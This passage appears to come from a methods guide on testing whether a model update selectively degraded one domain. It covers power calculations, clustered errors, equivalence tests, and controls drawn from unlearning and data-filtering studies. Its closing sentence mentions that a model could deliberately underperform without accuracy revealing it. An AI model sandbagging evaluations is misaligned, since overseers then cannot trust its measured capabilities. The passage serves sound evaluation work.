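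The mathematics loss is therefore statistically significant and the code loss is not. Someone might conclude that the change damaged mathematics and spared code, although code fell further. Someone else might look only at the size of the falls and conclude that code suffered more. Neither conclusion follows, because neither person has tested the difference between the domains. That difference is 1.9 points, with a standard error of

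$$\sqrt{0.94^2 + 2.70^2} \approx 2.86 \text{ points},$$

which gives a 95% interval from −3.7 to +7.5. Code may have lost up to 7.5 points more than mathematics, or up to 3.7 points less.

The answer is the same in log-odds. If all items have a discriminating power of 1 and the version-to-version loss is the same for every item in a domain, then for any item

$$\frac{P(\text{lost})}{P(\text{gained})} = \frac{P_0(1-P_1)}{(1-P_0)P_1} = e^{\text{loss in logits}},$$

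where *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the old and new models' chances of success. The item's difficulty cancels, so the ratio of losses to gains estimates the loss directly. It is ln(60/30) = 0.69 logits in mathematics and ln(14/6) = 0.85 in code. The difference is 0.15 logits, with an interval from −0.90 to +1.21.

### How many items are enough?

A test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which is 8 points in the example. Adding mathematics items would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 164 code items.

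If a share *p* of the items flips in each domain, the number of items needed per domain to detect a difference *d* between the domains' losses is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2p}{d^2}.$$

| Share of items that flip | To detect 2 points | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,960 | 870 | 310 |
| 10% | 3,920 | 1,750 | 630 |
| 20% | 7,850 | 3,490 | 1,260 |

If 10% of items flip, detecting a 3-point difference in loss between two domains takes about 1,750 items in each. Detecting a 3-point loss within one domain takes half as many, about 875, and Miller reaches a similar figure, 969, under slightly different assumptions. A benchmark large enough to detect a loss in code may therefore be too small to show that code declined more than mathematics.

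Collecting several answers per item can partly make up for having few items. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 items, increasing the number of answers per item from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

### Related items and many domains

All these calculations treat items as independent, but many tests contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage or several variants of one problem. The tester should then add up the deviations within each group before squaring them. If *d* is an item's change in score and *d̄* the average change, the clustered standard error is

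$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{groups}}\Big(\sum_{i \in \text{group}} (d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

Suppose the 1,000 mathematics items are 250 problems in four variants each, and the variants of a problem always flip together. The standard error doubles, and the interval for the mathematics loss now runs from −6.7 to +0.7. The effect can be even larger on real benchmarks. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error of a model's score on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

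Repeated runs also create groups. Across Yuan's eight training runs, the models lost 45 correct answers on the task that required a tool call in JSON, but these losses fell on only 17 different items, and five items accounted for 28 of them. Counting these as 45 independent failures would exaggerate the evidence. A claim about a training method, rather than one released model, also needs several training runs.

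Testing many domains also raises the chance of a false alarm, as with CrowdStrike's 121 client descriptions. Holm's method corrects for this by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten domains, the smallest must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on, and the tester stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged domains, so it suits a first screening better than a public accusation. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either method to every comparison in the analysis, including those the analyst might have left out of a report.

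Kübler and colleagues instead test whether the largest drop on any benchmark is larger than chance would produce. This is a good way to find out whether an update did harm somewhere, but it does not test for selectivity. The null hypothesis is that no benchmark got worse, so a large uniform loss would also lead the test to reject it.

### Showing that a loss is too small to matter

In the example, the interval for code includes losses of up to 10 points, so the result does not show that code was unharmed. To support a claim of no meaningful loss, the tester needs an equivalence test, usually two one-sided tests (TOST). The tester first declares a margin, such as 5 points, then runs one test to rule out a loss of 5 points or more and another to rule out a gain of 5 points or more. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin.

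In the example, the 90% interval for mathematics is −4.6 to −1.4, so mathematics passes at a margin of 5 points despite its statistically significant loss. Code fails because its interval, −9.3 to −0.4, extends beyond the margin. The difference between the domains also fails, with an interval from −2.8 to +6.6. The data therefore do not show whether the loss was selective.

*NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, provides an example of a detectable but tolerable difference. Paired tests detected a difference between the languages of up to 4.8 points in four of the 12 models tested, but all 12 passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. That margin is too wide for most questions about degradation, because a model that had lost 8 points in one domain could pass.

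Claims of equivalence rarely meet this standard. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had a margin declared in advance. In 309 comparisons based on one vendor's recent compressed models, the data could establish equivalence within 2 points in 17% of cases, detect a difference in 6%, and do neither in 78%.

The number of items needed depends on how many answers flip, not much on how hard the test is. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points typically takes 2,164 items on MMLU but only 749 on GPQA, where compressed models' answers flip much less often. Singh's formula is meant to give 80% power but gives about 60%, because an equivalence test can fail on either side. Reaching 80% takes about 1.4 times as many items, or roughly 3,000 for MMLU and 1,040 for GPQA.

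### Negative controls: models with general damage

A test for selective loss should come out negative when the loss is general, and the best way to check this is to run it where there is no selective loss. The simplest control compares the old model with itself. Kaplan ran 40 versions of two models twice each on the self-interest questions, and the 95% interval for the difference between runs excluded zero in two cases, as expected by chance.

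For a stricter control, the tester damages copies of the old model at random, for example by adding noise to the weights, until their average loss across domains matches the new model's. The tester then runs the whole procedure on these copies and should find a common-cause loss. If many of the copies show a selective loss in code instead, the items are not as well matched as the tester thought.

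The damaged copies also show how much each capability tends to decline under general damage, which is the baseline a selective loss has to exceed. If copies that lose 3 points in mathematics typically lose 5 in code, a single strength of damage would explain the whole gap in the worked example. The spread between copies matters too. Suppose the tester makes 19 copies. If the new model's damage were of the same kind as theirs, its gap between code and mathematics would be larger than all of theirs by chance only once in 20 times.

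When there are many tasks, the tester can estimate the strength of the damage from a few calibration tasks, as Wang and Bagci did. These tasks should lie outside the suspected domain, because a selective loss there would inflate the estimate and make the loss harder to detect. An outside tester cannot damage a closed model's weights, so they have to use a profile from open models and accept more uncertainty.

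### Positive controls: models that lack one domain

The test should also detect selective losses. Researchers trying to keep dangerous knowledge out of models have created suitable examples by filtering a subject out of the pre-training data or training a finished model to "unlearn" it. They then measure the damage to the target subject, to closely related subjects and to distant ones.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Filtering individual medical tokens slightly lowered their biology scores but did not affect their scores in other sciences or in subjects outside science.

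Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a smaller model on Wikipedia without its biology articles. They measured how well it predicted text in biology, in related subjects (medicine, chemistry and the environment) and in general ones such as history and culture. It did worse on biology and slightly worse on the related subjects, but better on the general ones, because the same amount of training covered fewer topics. A uniform loss of ability could not make one domain worse and another better, so a useful test should classify this result as selective.

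| Model under test | Target domain | Related domains | Distant domains | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, run again | No change | No change | No change | No loss |
| Old model with random damage | As the profile predicts | As the profile predicts | As the profile predicts | Common cause |
| Model without the target domain | Large loss | Small loss | No loss, or a gain | Selective loss |

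The small loss in related domains helps testers check whether knowledge is gone. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured how close each piece of retained text was to the unlearned text in the model's internal representation, and found that performance fell more on closer text. *PreUnlearn* (2026) also reports losses separately for the target, closely related passages and distant subjects. If a model seems to have lost chemistry but its scores in neighbouring subjects have not dropped, the tester should suspect a faulty chemistry test or a refusal before concluding that the knowledge is gone.

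How far the damage spreads depends on the method and the model, so one positive control is not enough. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models that had forgotten the target equally well. With one unlearning method, the model whose knowledge was most entangled lost about four times as much in adjacent subjects as the least entangled models. With another method, RMU, there was no clear difference. *DETER* (2026), which suppresses medical knowledge during pre-training, compared variants with equal general performance and found that restricting the suppression to medical tokens reduced the spillover into biology. Matching the models matters in both studies because a method that did more damage overall would also spread more of it.

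A complete loss of medical knowledge is easy to detect, and a real update is unlikely to cause one. Kaplan's graded doses are more informative. Kaplan trained models on data with harmful shares from 1% to 100% to see how large the share had to be before the test responded. A tester could similarly weaken the unlearning in steps and record the smallest selective loss that the procedure reliably detects.

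### Recovery tests

A confirmed selective loss in coding may reflect a change in behaviour rather than a lost capability. The easiest way to check is to improve the prompts. The tester tries several prompts, adds worked examples and allows more reasoning. The tester then picks the best prompt for each version on a separate set of items and compares the versions on the original set. Both versions need the same prompting effort, since a better prompt would probably have helped the old one too. If the gap closes, the new model kept the capability but no longer showed it under the ordinary prompt.

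If the gap remains, the tester can briefly retrain both versions on domain examples that do not contain the test's answers, and measure how much training the new version needs to match the old one.

The size of a loss is a poor guide to whether a model's knowledge is hidden or missing, but retraining can help show which it is. Shilov and colleagues retrained several models on a mixture that was half biology, until each predicted biology text as well as a model that had never lost that knowledge. The model that had unlearned biology through RMU needed 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology, while the models that had never trained on biology articles needed 325 to 350 steps, or 85 to 92 million tokens. Rathi and Radford found the same pattern in medicine. Their largest RMU model started further behind than the model trained with medical tokens removed, but it recovered with one-thirteenth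 as many tokens.

These models can serve as reference points for the recovery test. If the new model catches up about as fast as an unlearned one, its loss is probably a change in behaviour. If it takes as long as a filtered one, the capability has probably gone. The comparison should use models of similar size, because Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less retraining to recover, relative to their pre-training. Slow recovery can also reflect general damage that makes a model learn everything more slowly. To check for this, Shilov and colleagues retrained models that they had deliberately undertrained so that their general performance was equally poor.

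Outsiders can rarely retrain a closed model, so if prompting fails to recover the capability, they cannot tell whether the model has lost it. A model could also underperform deliberately, which accuracy alone would not show.
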